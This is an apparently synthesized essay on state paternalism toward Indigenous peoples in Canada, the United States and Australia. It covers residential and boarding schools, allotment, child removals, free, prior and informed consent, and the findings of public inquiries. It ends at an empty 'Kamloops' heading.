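# Paternalism toward Indigenous Peoples and the Requirement of Free, Prior and Informed Consent

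## The policies, the consent requirement and the question they raise

From the early nineteenth century until well into the twentieth, governments in the United States, Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families, broke up land that Indigenous peoples held in common and suppressed Indigenous languages. Officials commonly said that these policies would improve Indigenous lives. By contrast, under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, a state should obtain an Indigenous people's free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) before making many of the decisions that affect them.

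Paternalism means interfering with a person or a group without their consent, on the ground that it is for their own good. A government that seizes a valley because settlers want it acts paternalistically only if it also claims that the valley's owners will be better off as small farmers. This justification can be sincere, a pretext, or some of both. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, in *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), concluded that Canada wanted to shed its legal and financial obligations to Aboriginal people and gain control of their land. The Australian government took a much kinder view of its own country's past. After a national inquiry into child removal, it stressed that people of "good will" had often carried out the removals, as the Australian Human Rights Commission (2000) noted.

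Children complicate the definition a little, because adults don't ask young children to consent to school. These policies instead overrode the parents and the community that would otherwise have raised the child.

An assimilation policy is state action meant to replace a people's language, customs and institutions with those of the dominant society. Paul Hasluck, the Australian minister who pressed the policy on the states from 1951, expected that in time all people of Aboriginal descent "will live like other white Australians do" (quoted in Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, *Bringing them Home*, 1997). Self-determination, the rival idea, is a people's right to decide its own political status and its economic, social and cultural development. The right belongs to the people as a whole, so a family that chooses to move to the city and speak English does not violate it.

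### Schools, removals and allotment

Canada's residential schools were boarding schools for Indigenous children, which the state funded and churches mostly ran. Missionaries already ran a few when Canada became a country in 1867, and in 1883 the federal government moved to set up three large ones in the west. The main denominations were Roman Catholic, Anglican, United, Methodist and Presbyterian. The churches' partnership with the government lasted until 1969, and the last federally supported schools stayed open until the late 1990s.

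The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada explains that the usual total of 139 schools counts the schools and residences covered by a compensation settlement with former pupils. In 1930, around the system's peak, 80 schools were operating. The usual total of about 150,000 pupils is a federal minimum estimate for First Nations, Métis and Inuit children over the whole period.

The degree of compulsion behind those numbers varied. *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (Feir 2013) describes a 1920 law that required "Indian" children between seven and fifteen to attend school. A day school could satisfy the law, but a federal official had wide discretion over which school each child attended, and children with no other school within reach had to board. Parents who refused risked fines or prison. Residential schools accounted for more than half of the children's school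 enrolments in 1945 and less than a fifth by 1965, as the government moved pupils into ordinary public schools.

The United States began earlier, in 1819, when Congress created an annual fund for educating Native Americans. Officials gave much of the money to churches. The Department of the Interior's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (Newland, 2024) lists 417 federal boarding schools that operated in 37 states or territories between 1819 and 1969. It counts only schools that housed and taught their pupils, received federal support and opened before 1969. Religious bodies operated 210 of them. Another 1,025 institutions, including day schools and church boarding schools without federal money, did not meet these criteria.

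There is no total for American pupils comparable to Canada's 150,000. Newland's staff identified 18,624 children by name, a figure he treats as an undercount. The use of force is easier to document, at least in particular cases. In December 1890 the army took 104 Hopi children from their families and sent them to a boarding school. Four years later, cavalry arrested 19 Hopi leaders who had refused to send more children, and the government held them on Alcatraz Island until September 1895. When boarding schools fell out of favour, the government instead supported removing children into foster care and adoption with non-Indian families. Congress repudiated that practice in the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978.

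In Australia, each state wrote its own law, and there was no single national school system of this sort. Victoria's law came first, in 1869, according to the timeline in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Bringing them home* (2007), a community guide to the 1997 inquiry. Western Australia's act of 1905 made an official, the Chief Protector, the legal guardian of every Aboriginal and "half-caste" child under sixteen. In much of the country such an official could order a removal without first proving neglect to a court. Local "protectors", usually police officers, carried out these laws. The children went to missions, government settlements and children's homes, and later to white foster and adoptive families.

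From 1940, starting in New South Wales, authorities switched to general child welfare law, under which a court had to find neglect. The Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission argues that this changed less than it might seem, because courts treated poverty as neglect and the same police and welfare staff went on removing children. By 1969 every state had repealed its "protection" laws on removal.

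Estimates of how many children were removed are much less precise for Australia than for Canada. The inquiry concluded that authorities forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from about 1910 to 1970. Many records have not survived, so the range relies on surveys of adults, whose results differ. About a third of the people in one New South Wales town reported a childhood separation of five years or more, while a national survey in 1994 found that 10 per cent of those over 25 had been removed. The inquiry thought the second figure was too low because many who had lived through the early decades had died. The government of the day thought the inquiry's own figure was too high.

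The fourth policy, allotment, divided reservations into individual plots. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the US President do this "whenever in his opinion" the land suited farming or grazing. The text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, gave 160 acres to each head of a family, 80 to a single adult or an orphan, and 40 to other children. If someone had not picked a plot within four years, a government agent could pick it for them. The government then held the title in trust for 25 years. The Act exempted several large tribes at first, but later laws brought them in.

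According to the archives' background material, supporters of allotment expected it to end paternalistic supervision, because independent farmers would not need an agency to look after them. Yet they proposed a measure that a tribe had no power to decline.

The government put the land left over after allotment up for sale, and much of the land allotted to individuals was later sold too. Native peoples controlled 138 million acres in 1887, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. By 1934, more than 86 million of those acres, over 60 per cent, had passed to non-Native owners, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*, a timeline entry on the act. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* puts the loss at 90 million acres. Congress ended allotment in 1934 with the Indian Reorganization Act, which also restored some tribal authority over reservations.

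### From assimilation to consent

International law was at first close to the assimilationist position. In 1957 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 107, the first treaty devoted to Indigenous peoples. It offered them protection, but it assumed that they would gradually merge into the national society and put governments in charge of the process. National policy changed before the treaty did. In 1965 Australian ministers reworded assimilation so that Aboriginal people "will choose" to live like other Australians, which acknowledged choice but still assumed what they would choose. A new Australian government took office in 1972 with self-determination in its programme. In 1989 the ILO replaced Convention 107 with Convention 169, which drops the goal of integration and requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching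 agreement.

The General Assembly adopted UNDRIP on 13 September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the American delegation called the text confusing, and Canada complained that its land provisions were too broad and might reopen matters already settled by treaty. All four states later endorsed the declaration, Australia in 2009 and the others in 2010. Canada described it as "aspirational" when endorsing it. As a General Assembly resolution, the declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, but Canada's parliament passed a law in 2021 to implement it.

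The consent standard's requirements are easiest to see in cases that fail to meet them. The fullest official account of the standard is *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council.

*Free* means without coercion, intimidation or manipulation. On Cape Barren Island, off Tasmania, officials threatened some Indigenous families that their children would be removed if they did not consent to the removal. A signature obtained this way does not count as consent under the standard.

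*Prior* means before the decision, and early enough to change the plan. The Dawes Act required a tribe's consent too late, after the President had decided to divide its reservation. By then the tribe could decide only whether to sell its unallotted land to the government.

*Informed* means that people know what they are agreeing to, in a language and form they understand, including the likely harms and whether it can be undone. Some Australian parents gave up their children on the promise of a good education. The inquiry found that the institutions essentially trained the children for menial labour.

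*Consent* means an explicit agreement, given through the people's own representatives, who were able to say no. Taking part in discussions is not enough. The Expert Mechanism criticises a Norwegian case in which the Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation to support its ruling, although the parliament had not agreed to the measure. That participation would probably have satisfied a duty to consult, the weaker obligation to hear a people out and respond.

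The right to give or withhold consent is collective, so a developer cannot obtain consent by collecting signatures from individuals. Agreement to the first phase of a project also does not cover later phases. It is contested whether the right amounts to a veto, meaning a power to stop a measure by refusing it, whatever the other side's reasons. The Expert Mechanism thinks the word distracts from the point, and accepts that a state may sometimes override a refusal if it can show that this is necessary and proportionate.

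### Two lessons

Most people who learn this history conclude that the policies were wrong. They may still be drawing different lessons from it.

One lesson is that the promised benefits were false or badly judged. A false benefit never arrives, as with allotments on land too dry to farm. A badly judged one arrives but takes away something the recipients valued more, as when a child learns English and can no longer talk to her grandmother. The other lesson is that imposing a benefit on a people without their consent wrongs them even when the benefit is real and worth having.

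Someone who has learned only the first lesson will want better evidence, pilot schemes, competent teachers and an honest count of the losses. Once these are in place, they have no further reason to ask permission, whereas someone who accepts the second lesson thinks they still have a duty to ask.

A failed policy can't show which of the two views is right. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient without asking and botches the operation. Everyone agrees that the patient has a grievance, but the case doesn't show whether the grievance is about the missing consent, the injury or both. To find out, one has to imagine the operation going well and ask whether the patient would still have a complaint. Allotment is like the botched operation, because the President needed no tribe's agreement and Native people lost most of their land. Someone who values consent only as a guard against bad policy will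 condemn the Dawes Act, and so will someone who thinks consent is owed regardless. More examples of failed policies don't help separate the two views, because both lead to the same verdict each time.

The informative cases are therefore those where some of the benefit may have been real. Feir estimates that attending a Canadian residential school raised pupils' chances of finishing high school and finding work but weakened their ties to Aboriginal language and community life, though her estimates depend on contestable assumptions. The Native American Rights Fund's *Trigger Points* (2019), a research review that is harshly critical of the American schools, also records that some former pupils used skills they learned there to work for their own communities. For anyone who holds the second lesson, findings like these are more a test of it than a defence of the schools, because they raise the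 question of whether the policy would still have been wrong if the gains had been as large as its supporters hoped.

If confident officials got it wrong in several countries over more than a century, that is a good reason to make them ask first. This is a strong argument for a consent requirement, but it belongs to the first lesson. Because it rests on the poor judgement of outsiders, it weakens as their judgement improves, and an authority with an excellent record could claim an exemption. The second lesson, if true, allows no exemption on that ground.

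The second lesson, that consent is owed even when things go well, might not be true. States compel all sorts of parents to send their children to school, and few people think this wrongs them as long as the schools are decent. A defender of the lesson has to explain what was different here. One possible answer is that the parents had little say over the law that took their children, because, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, Canada denied full participation in political life to Aboriginal people who would not give up their Aboriginal identity. Another is that ordinary compulsory schooling is not intended to end the community the children come from. Neither answer can be established from the historical record alone. We can learn from the record what happened and what people gained or lost by it, but the claim about consent also needs a moral argument.

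## What officials said the policies were for, and what they knew

The officials who ran these policies, and the reformers who pressed for them, wrote a great deal about their reasons, both in public advocacy and in confidential advice to ministers, which tends to be franker about money. They usually cited the welfare of Indigenous people and the convenience of the state together, sometimes in one sentence, so separating the two takes care.

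### Benefits to Indigenous people and benefits to the state

Richard Henry Pratt, an American army officer, founded the Carlisle boarding school in Pennsylvania in 1879. He is remembered for telling a conference on charities, "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man." His argument around that line was egalitarian in its way, though the line now sounds like pure hatred. In *Kill the Indian, and Save the Man* (1892), Pratt argued that an Indigenous child is "born a blank, like all the rest of us", and that a white infant raised among Indians would grow up with their language and habits. He wanted Indians to have the same liberty and opportunity as other Americans.

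Pratt thought treaties that gave tribes annual payments and protected reservations did more damage than massacres, because they kept Indians apart from white society. The liberty he had in mind for Indians did not include staying in a tribe. Although his stated complaint was about isolation rather than expense, ending the payments and reservations would also have served the state's interest by relieving the government of treaty obligations.

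In early 1879 the Canadian government sent Nicholas Flood Davin, a journalist, to look at American industrial schools, boarding schools that taught farming and trades. In his confidential *Report on Industrial Schools for Indians and Half-Breeds*, Davin (1879) called the education of Indigenous children "a sacred duty". He also hoped that it would help white settlement and make governing the region "easy and not expensive". He thought day schools would not work because children went home each night to their parents' influence.

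Canada's western treaties had promised schools in return for land. Davin regretted the promise because it might lead chiefs to believe "they had some right to a voice" in how the schools were run. He said Chief Prince was already giving trouble over this.

Yet Davin had just met Cherokee representatives in Washington, who told him that their nation had controlled its public schools since 1842. About 2,800 children attended, and most of the teachers were Indian. Davin treated this as proof that schooling worked, but did not recommend Indigenous control of schools in Canada. However, the Cherokee and other representatives also told him that, among other tribes they considered less civilised, the main thing was to separate children from their parents.

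Lawrence Vankoughnet, the department's senior civil servant, was blunter about the financial returns. He called spending on Indians "a good investment" because they would eventually pay into the public revenue instead of drawing on it. The remark appears in *Residential Schools* (1996), part of the report of the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, a Canadian public inquiry. The budget for the first schools fits his reasoning better than Davin's sacred duty. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *They Came for the Children*, the government budgeted $44,000 for three schools in a year when it cut the department's overall budget by $140,000. The department then reduced food relief to people facing starvation after the buffalo disappeared.

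US Senator Henry Dawes argued for allotment, the division of tribal land, at a meeting of reformers at Lake Mohonk, New York, in 1885. He said that every family in the Cherokee Nation had a home and that the nation had no debt. But he thought it could progress no further while it held its land in common, because it lacked selfishness, which he considered the basis of civilisation. By his own account, then, Dawes wanted the Cherokee to acquire a motive that he valued and they apparently did not, rather than to rescue them from poverty.

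More practically, some supporters hoped allotment would protect Indian families from settlers who were already taking reservation land. A family that held title to its own plot, and could not sell it for 25 years, might at least keep that plot. But critics in Congress had warned well before the Dawes Act passed that allotment threatened Indian land. In 1880 a minority of the House Committee on Indian Affairs called the supposed benefits of an earlier allotment bill a pretext for getting at Indian land. Senator Henry Teller predicted in 1881 that Indians would one day curse the people who had claimed to be defending them.

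Duncan Campbell Scott, who headed Canada's Department of Indian Affairs from 1913 to 1932, told a parliamentary committee in 1920, "I want to get rid of the Indian problem." The Royal Commission's *Conclusions* (1996) shows that the committee was examining the part of a bill that concerned enfranchisement, by which a person stopped being an Indian in law and became an ordinary citizen. Many accounts, including Facing History's teaching resource *Until There Is Not a Single Indian in Canada*, connect Scott's words with compulsory school attendance, which was in a different part of the same bill.

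FNESC's *1920-1927 Indian Act Becomes More Restrictive* (2015), a collection of documents for schools in British Columbia, reprints more of the testimony. Scott argued that a century of official "tutelage" had weakened people who could support themselves. On its face this is an argument against paternalism, much like the claim that allotment would free Indians from supervision. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Indian Act* (1920) then allowed the government to enfranchise people who had not asked for it. Two officials and one member of the band judged whether a person was fit, and the person's own attitude was only "a factor" in their decision. According to the University of Saskatchewan's summary of the bill, an enfranchised person lost access to treaty rights, so the state also stood to gain.

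A. O. Neville, who became Chief Protector of Aborigines in Western Australia in 1915, based his plans on ancestry, which Pratt thought made no difference. He expected Aboriginal people without white ancestors to die out, and wanted those of mixed descent to marry into the white population. He promised the children he removed a place in white society, and wrote in 1947 that the native "must be helped in spite of himself". But at a conference of officials in 1937, he looked forward to a time when Australians would forget there had ever been any Aborigines. That would have ended an expense and a political problem for the state, but the benefit he promised Aboriginal people depended on there being fewer of them in each generation.

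Pratt was probably sincere, and Neville seems to have believed in his programme too. A whole government's sincerity is harder to judge, but a rough test is what it did when helping the children meant spending more money. Canada faced that choice in 1907.

### The medical warnings

In the spring of 1907 Peter Bryce, the chief medical officer of Canada's Department of Indian Affairs, inspected 35 boarding and industrial schools on the prairies and left a questionnaire with each principal. Fifteen schools returned usable answers, covering 1,537 present and former pupils over an average of fourteen years. Bryce (1907) calculated in *Report on the Indian Schools of Manitoba and the Northwest Territories* that 24 per cent of these pupils were dead and another 7 per cent were sick. At File Hills in Saskatchewan, which sent the most complete return, 69 per cent of the 31 former pupils had died. Where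 the principals gave a cause, it was almost always tuberculosis.

Bryce traced part of the problem to how the government paid for the schools. It had at first covered all the costs of the industrial schools, but an order of 1892 replaced this with a fixed yearly grant for each pupil, to force the managers to economise. High River had been spending about $186 a year on each child and now received $130. Since an empty bed brought in no money and principals had trouble finding pupils, Bryce was not surprised that they admitted sick children. To save fuel, many schools kept double windows on for at least seven months of the year, and the children spent about ten hours a night in the same foul air.

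The 24 per cent figure includes people who died after leaving school and is not a yearly death rate. Some principals reported on all their pupils, others only on those who had left. Bryce had no comparison group of children who had stayed at home, where tuberculosis was also common. In 1909 he and another doctor, J. D. Lafferty, examined 243 children at eight schools in Alberta. They found signs of the disease in every child awaiting admission and concluded that children first caught it at home. So we cannot tell from these figures how many pupils would have lived if they had never gone to school.

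If most new pupils arrived with an early infection, that doesn't excuse the department, which had all the more reason to give them fresh air, good food and medical care. Bryce pointed out that parents look after the health of a child who goes home from school each night, whereas a boarding school takes over that responsibility. George Adami, a pathologist who examined pupils at one large school, thought treatment could stop early cases.

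The department published Bryce's 1907 findings but never his recommendations, and Canadian newspapers reported the deaths that year. In *The Story of a National Crime*, a pamphlet he issued after the government retired him, Bryce (1922) accused Scott of blocking the proposals that followed the 1909 examination. Bryce had a grievance, having been passed over for a senior post he thought he deserved, and he used part of the pamphlet to plead for his job back. He was also careless with at least one number, giving the File Hills death rate as 75 per cent. He left out the new contracts with the churches, from 1910, which raised the grants and set some health standards. Wartime inflation then offset much of the increase in the grants.

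Even without Bryce, there is evidence that officials knew about the deaths. In a history of the department published in 1914, Scott wrote that half of all pupils "did not live to benefit" from their schooling. *Expansion and Consolidation*, a historical account of the schools, quotes this admission and remarks on how coolly he made it. Scott didn't explain how he reached the estimate, which is about double Bryce's, so it is better evidence of what he believed than of how many died.

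On 8 June 1920 Arthur Meighen, the responsible minister, told Parliament that tuberculosis among Indians was not decreasing. Just over three weeks later, the law making school attendance compulsory received royal assent. According to Bryce, the department budgeted $10,000 a year to control the disease among about 105,000 people. The city of Ottawa, with a similar population, had spent more than three times as much on tuberculosis patients in 1919.

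Bryce supported the schools. His first recommendation in 1907 was to build more of them, since only 30 per cent of school-age children were attending. He wanted them close to the reserves, with proper medical inspection and full government funding. He proposed a board of trustees with one member from each church, but did not mention a seat for parents. He thought the state was handling the children's schooling badly, but he doesn't seem to have doubted that it was the state's responsibility.

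The American government got its own warning in 1928. Hubert Work, the Secretary of the Interior, had asked a private research institute to examine the government's work with Indians. Lewis Meriam led a team of specialists who spent about seven months visiting reservations, schools and hospitals. Their report, *The Problem of Indian Administration*, described the care of children in boarding schools as "grossly inadequate". The schools spent about eleven cents a day on each child's food, housed pupils in crowded dormitories and relied on their labour to keep running. The team also criticised allotment, saying the government had acted as though private ownership would magically turn people into farmers.

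Meriam got a better response than Bryce had. Congress gave the schools more money for food and clothing, and his findings contributed to the 1934 act that ended allotment. His team also went further than Bryce in supporting choice, as they thought the government should help Indians who wanted to keep their old way of life as well as those who wanted to join white society. But a choice for individuals doesn't give a tribe the power to reject a policy.

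### Schools that parents asked for

The schools can be viewed more favourably. Many Indigenous leaders asked for schooling. Augustine Shingwauk, an Ojibwe chief, travelled to Toronto in 1871 to seek support for a school for his people, and missionaries later opened one that bore his name. In Minnesota, a Chippewa orator called White Cloud asked Davin to tell his people in Canada to educate their children. *From Truth Comes Reconciliation* (2021), edited by Rodney Clifton and Mark DeWolf, argues that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission gave too little weight to the schools' benefits and to their staff's good intentions. The Royal Commission condemned the system but accepted that scores of pupils benefited from their education and that some teachers gave years to what they saw as "a noble experiment".

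Education was not just a cover story, then, but a parent could ask for a school without agreeing to the kind Davin proposed. Treaty 1, which Canada signed in southern Manitoba in 1871, promised a school on each reserve "whenever the Indians of the reserve should desire it". Under that wording, the community decides whether to have a school, and the school is close to home. Davin proposed schools away from the parents, and thought chiefs should have no say in them.

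Distance seems to have mattered to parents. Between 1900 and 1906, attendance fell from 1,018 to 693 at the industrial schools, most of which were far from the reserves, and rose from 1,146 to 1,739 at boarding schools, which were mostly on or near reserves. Bryce listed parents' dislike of having their children so far away among the causes of the fall, along with weak staff and the poor prospects of graduates. Distance can't have been the only objection, because day schools let children sleep at home and, on average, fewer than half of their enrolled pupils turned up. Some families lived by hunting and moved often, and others may have seen little use in what the schools taught.

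Staff at the Shingwauk school noticed the reluctance and complained in their report for 1892 that Indians did not "seem to show any great appreciation" of the school's work for their children, according to *Opposition on the Reserves* (2021), a blog post by the Canadian Landowner Alliance. The report came about twenty years after Chief Shingwauk's journey.

Davin had expected opposition. He suggested extra tea and sugar for parents who sent their children to day school regularly, and compulsion later, once bands had become "more amenable". Canada issued its first rules for compelling attendance in 1894 and tightened them with an act of Parliament in 1920. Under that act, a truant officer could enter any place where he believed there were school-age children. After three days' notice, he could arrest a child without a warrant.

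Provinces compelled white children to attend school too, so compulsion alone doesn't prove that the act had an aim other than education. Its other provisions are better evidence of its aim. The head of the department could choose each child's school and could spend the treaty money of children at boarding schools on running those schools. Chiefs and councils gained a right to inspect the school, at times the principal and the government's local agent agreed on.

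Peter Kelly, a Haida minister, chaired the committee of the Allied Indian Tribes of British Columbia. At a meeting in Victoria in August 1923, he told Scott that basic reading, writing and arithmetic were no longer enough, according to minutes that FNESC reprints. His people wanted an institution that would fit their young men and women for "the larger public life of this country". In one district, he said, several pupils had qualified for high school but had to stop because the department made no provision for them to continue. Kelly had attended an industrial school himself and spent half his days there on farm work. He admitted that the work had done him good, but he came from a place with no farmland and would rather have learned something he could use.

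If education had been the overriding aim, pupils who reached high school would have been an obvious group to support. Scott asked Kelly to summarize his views in half a page for the minister. During the same talks, Kelly's committee was pressing for recognition of its peoples' title to their land. Its members plainly saw no conflict between wanting better schools and remaining distinct peoples, a combination Scott's 1920 bill was meant to rule out.

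At the same meeting, Scott explained that the department could put an Indian with tuberculosis in hospital against his will. He said it would be like an arrest, "but of course a beneficial arrest". The policy was not purely paternalistic, because forced isolation also protects other people. The delegates did not object to treatment, but several described hospitals that made Indian patients feel unwelcome or sent them home too early, and they asked for hospitals of their own. This was useful advice about how to make the policy work, though the policy did not require the delegates' agreement.

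### What the files leave out

This evidence supports a fairly firm judgement that many officials believed they were helping, that most also expected the state to gain, and that the people in charge of Canada's schools knew that large numbers of pupils were dying. The files are much poorer evidence of what happened to the pupils, because officials wrote nearly all of them and recorded what the department paid for or could inspect. Bryce's own tables list each school's acreage, water supply and heating but include almost nothing about what the children learned.

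When Bryce asked for figures on deaths in 1918, the department replied that it no longer collected vital statistics and had never noted causes of death in its reports. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, working from the surviving records, found that for about a third of the deaths it could confirm, neither the government nor the school had recorded the child's name.

The files also contain little about what pupils felt and remembered, except where an official happened to wonder about it. In 1943 a school principal in British Columbia sent the department a set of shackles that the school had used to chain runaways to their beds. In a letter that the Royal Commission quotes, R. Hoey, the official responsible for Indian welfare and training, wrote that he could now understand why so many Indians disliked the schools, and added, "Such memories do not fade out of the human consciousness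 very rapidly." His inference was reasonable, but he based it on the shackles and some reports of abuse, without hearing from the pupils.

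## What former pupils and public inquiries reported

Decades after Hoey's letter, governments in Australia, Canada and the United States asked former pupils what they remembered. Their answers provide information missing from the files. They also help with the question about consent, because better management could have resolved complaints about hunger and beatings, but perhaps not about losing a family and a language.

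### Three inquiries

Michael Lavarch, Australia's attorney-general, set up a national inquiry in May 1995. It took evidence in person from 535 Indigenous people and received hundreds of letters, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Front cover of the 1997 Bringing Them Home report*. Western NSW PHN's *Anniversary of the 1997 Bringing Them Home Report* lists foster parents, church representatives and state governments among the other witnesses.

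The terms of reference required the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, which ran the inquiry, to trace the laws and practices that had separated children from their families by "compulsion, duress" or undue influence. The inquiry therefore covered a mother who had signed a form under threat, but not one who had freely sent her child to a mission. Genocide Wildflower State's *In 1997 the Human Rights Commission Concluded it was Genocide* (2025), an article on a campaign website, includes the passage in which the commission concluded that the removals involved both systematic racial discrimination and genocide under international law.

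The settlement that ended former pupils' lawsuits against the government and churches created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada. Its mandate was to reveal the "complex truth" about the schools, fully document the harm they did and guide a process of reconciliation. It held seven national events and 238 days of local hearings in 77 communities. More than 6,750 people, mainly former pupils and their relatives, gave statements, some of them in prisons. The commission also conducted 96 interviews with former staff and their children.

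The settlement obliged the government and churches to hand over their records, but the commission had to go to court to get many of them. The national archives had as many as five million relevant documents and offered only to let the commission's researchers examine them on site. In January 2013 a judge ruled that the government had to produce them. A year later the commission needed another court order to obtain police files about abuse at a school in Fort Albany, Ontario.

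Deb Haaland, the Secretary of the Interior, launched the American inquiry in June 2021. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024) describes it as the first comprehensive federal effort of its kind. The department, which had run many of the schools, searched its own records and published its findings in 2022 and 2024. Haaland and Bryan Newland, who wrote the reports, also held twelve public meetings where former pupils could speak. The inquiry lists schools, burial sites and spending well, but it includes much less testimony than the Canadian report. The final volume recommended a formal apology and the return of some school land, but not reparations, according to Truthout's *At Least 973 Native Children Died*.

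### Complaints about conditions and complaints about removal

One way to sort the complaints is to ask whether a kind, well-funded boarding school would have prompted them too.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada reprinted Simon Baker's account of pleading for days with the school principal at Lytton, British Columbia, to get his brother to a doctor. His brother died of spinal meningitis. Noel Starblanket remembered a teacher at Qu'Appelle, Saskatchewan, breaking his nose. Other former pupils described rape by staff, and beatings and sexual assaults by unsupervised older pupils.

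Some parents had made similar complaints at the time. After a pupil died at the school in Kitamaat, British Columbia, in 1922, parents took their children out. They agreed to send them back only if the principal signed a promise to feed, clothe and look after them properly.

In 1904, a father went to the Kuper Island school to take his daughter home. The principal told him that by signing the admission form, he and his wife had given the government the right to decide when she left. "I am the father of this child," he replied, adding that he did not care what the government had to say. The parents had agreed to the school earlier, so the dispute was about whether they could change their minds.

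A school play illustrates the objection to forced change in a case that involved no violence. In 1967, pupils at the Shingwauk school in Ontario performed a scene in which an Elder and a young man compare old and new ways of life. Billy Diamond, who played the young man, had to conclude that the old ways "have shown us how to die". When the James Bay Cree saw a film of the play, they made no public comment, but they were shocked at how far the school was manipulating their children.

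Many of the losses former pupils described are harder to sort. Dorothy Ross was teasing another girl in their own language at Sioux Lookout, Ontario, when a staff member pulled her ear hard. A gentler teacher could have enforced English without hurting anyone, and the girls might still have lost the language. Archie Little said of his mother's high standing in their culture, "We lost that. It was taken away." A witness quoted by the Australian Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission said the moments they should have shared with their brother and mother were "forever lost".

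Some people said the experience had made it harder for them to be parents. Agnes Moses, whom older girls molested at a hostel in northern Canada, said it "wrecked my life as a mother, a wife, a woman". A safe school would have spared her that. But the Australian inquiry pointed out that children who grew up in institutions had no parents to learn from, which is true even when the institution is well run.

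Most witnesses had lived through both bad conditions and separation, and had little reason to distinguish between the two. We can't tell from their statements how many would have objected to a kind school. But at least one principal thought the opposition was general. In 1957 Albert Southard ruled out a student council at his Saskatchewan school because he thought that, so far as an Indian understood the department's policy, "he is against it".

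The later apologies covered removal as well as abuse. In 2008 Prime Minister Stephen Harper of Canada apologised for taking children from their homes and separating them from their cultures, and Prime Minister Kevin Rudd of Australia apologised for the removals there. ABC Color's *Canadá recuerda a las miles de víctimas del internamiento forzoso* (2026) recounts that Pope Francis apologised at the Vatican in April 2022 and again in Canada that July, expressing regret for church members' part in assimilation as well as for abuse. President Joe Biden apologised for the American schools in October 2024. An apology is a political decision and doesn't prove that removal was wrong in itself, but these governments expressed regret for more than bad management.

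### Good memories

Some former pupils spoke well of parts of school, often sport. Paul Andrew, who spent seven years at Grollier Hall in the Northwest Territories, said he had sometimes felt stupid, but in a gym few people were better than he was. Fred Sasakamoose played for the Duck Lake school team that won Saskatchewan's midget hockey championship in 1949, and became the first player with legal Indian status in the National Hockey League. Sympathetic staff encouraged Jackson Beardy, who became a prominent artist. Albert Canadien formed a band with other boys at Akaitcho Hall, a student residence, and later toured North America with a rock group.

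The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada included these accounts in its report, although many are partly about escape. Geraldine Shingoose took up athletics and the trombone to get away from abuse. "It was a relief," she said. Starblanket, whose teacher broke his nose, said that sport had kept him alive.

Still, explaining every good memory this way would be unfair. Andrew and Sasakamoose gained something they valued. Andrew could perhaps have had it at a day school with a decent gym, but Sasakamoose might have struggled to find the same coaching and competition at home. That counts in the school's favour, but it doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to send him there.

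### What the commission meant by "cultural genocide"

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada distinguished three kinds of genocide. Physical genocide is the mass killing of a group's members, biological genocide is the destruction of the group's capacity to reproduce, and cultural genocide is the destruction of the "structures and practices that allow the group to continue as a group". According to the commission, a state commits cultural genocide when it sets out to destroy a people's institutions, for example by seizing land, banning languages, persecuting spiritual leaders and disrupting families so that parents cannot pass on their culture.

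The 1948 United Nations Genocide Convention lists forcibly transferring a group's children to another group as a crime if the aim is to destroy the group as such, and the Australian inquiry based its legal conclusion on that clause. The convention does not list "cultural genocide", the Canadian phrase, which describes the policy but does not have the same legal force.

Some critics think the commission's phrase was too weak. In September 2026 the Permanent Peoples' Tribunal, an unofficial panel that gives opinions on human rights cases, argued that the finding had little practical effect because Canadian law barely criminalises genocide, according to CityNews' *Permanent Peoples’ Tribunal rules Canada failing to prosecute genocide of Indigenous people* (2026).

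The commission's definition of cultural genocide is useful for thinking about consent because it does not depend on how individual pupils fared. A government could commit cultural genocide even if every child left school healthy, literate and employed. Someone who thought assimilation was good for people would ask why a culture should continue if its members were better off without it. The commission answered that Canada had acted against Indigenous people's will. The commission's examples all involve force, so the definition doesn't cover people who give up their customs by choice.

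### Counting the dead

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Canada's Residential Schools* (2015) recorded 3,201 pupil deaths between 1867 and 2000 and identified 2,040 of the pupils by name. The count includes pupils who died during the school term or within a year of discharge, because schools often sent dying children home or to hospital. About three-quarters of the deaths occurred before 1940. Nearly half of the deaths with a recorded cause were from tuberculosis.

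The total may count a few children twice, because principals often reported how many pupils had died without naming them, and some of those pupils may also appear in the list of named deaths. But the total is probably too low overall. Schools may not have reported the deaths of children they had sent home, and the government destroyed 200,000 Indian Affairs files between 1936 and 1944. The commission was also still receiving documents when it finished its work.

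Nobody knows how much larger the real number of deaths is. Murray Sinclair, who chaired the commission, estimated about 6,000, according to APTN (2015), a Canadian Indigenous broadcaster. He also suggested that it could be five to ten times the recorded number, or roughly 16,000 to 32,000, according to Indigenous Watchdog, which tracks progress on the commission's recommendations. These estimates differ so widely that there is good reason to treat them as guesses.

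From 1941 to 1945, residential school pupils died at 4.9 times the rate of school-age Canadian children. In the 1960s, they still died at twice the rate. Like Bryce's figures, these rates don't show how many of the pupils who died would have survived at home.

Native News Online's *The Indian Boarding School Work Must Continue* reports that Newland's final volume confirmed at least 973 deaths at American federal boarding schools. The *Washington Post* later counted 3,104 deaths between 1828 and 1970. Without a total for American pupils, neither count can be converted to a death rate, so a comparison with the Canadian total would not show which country's schools were more dangerous. The Australian inquiry estimated removals rather than deaths.

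### Kamloops

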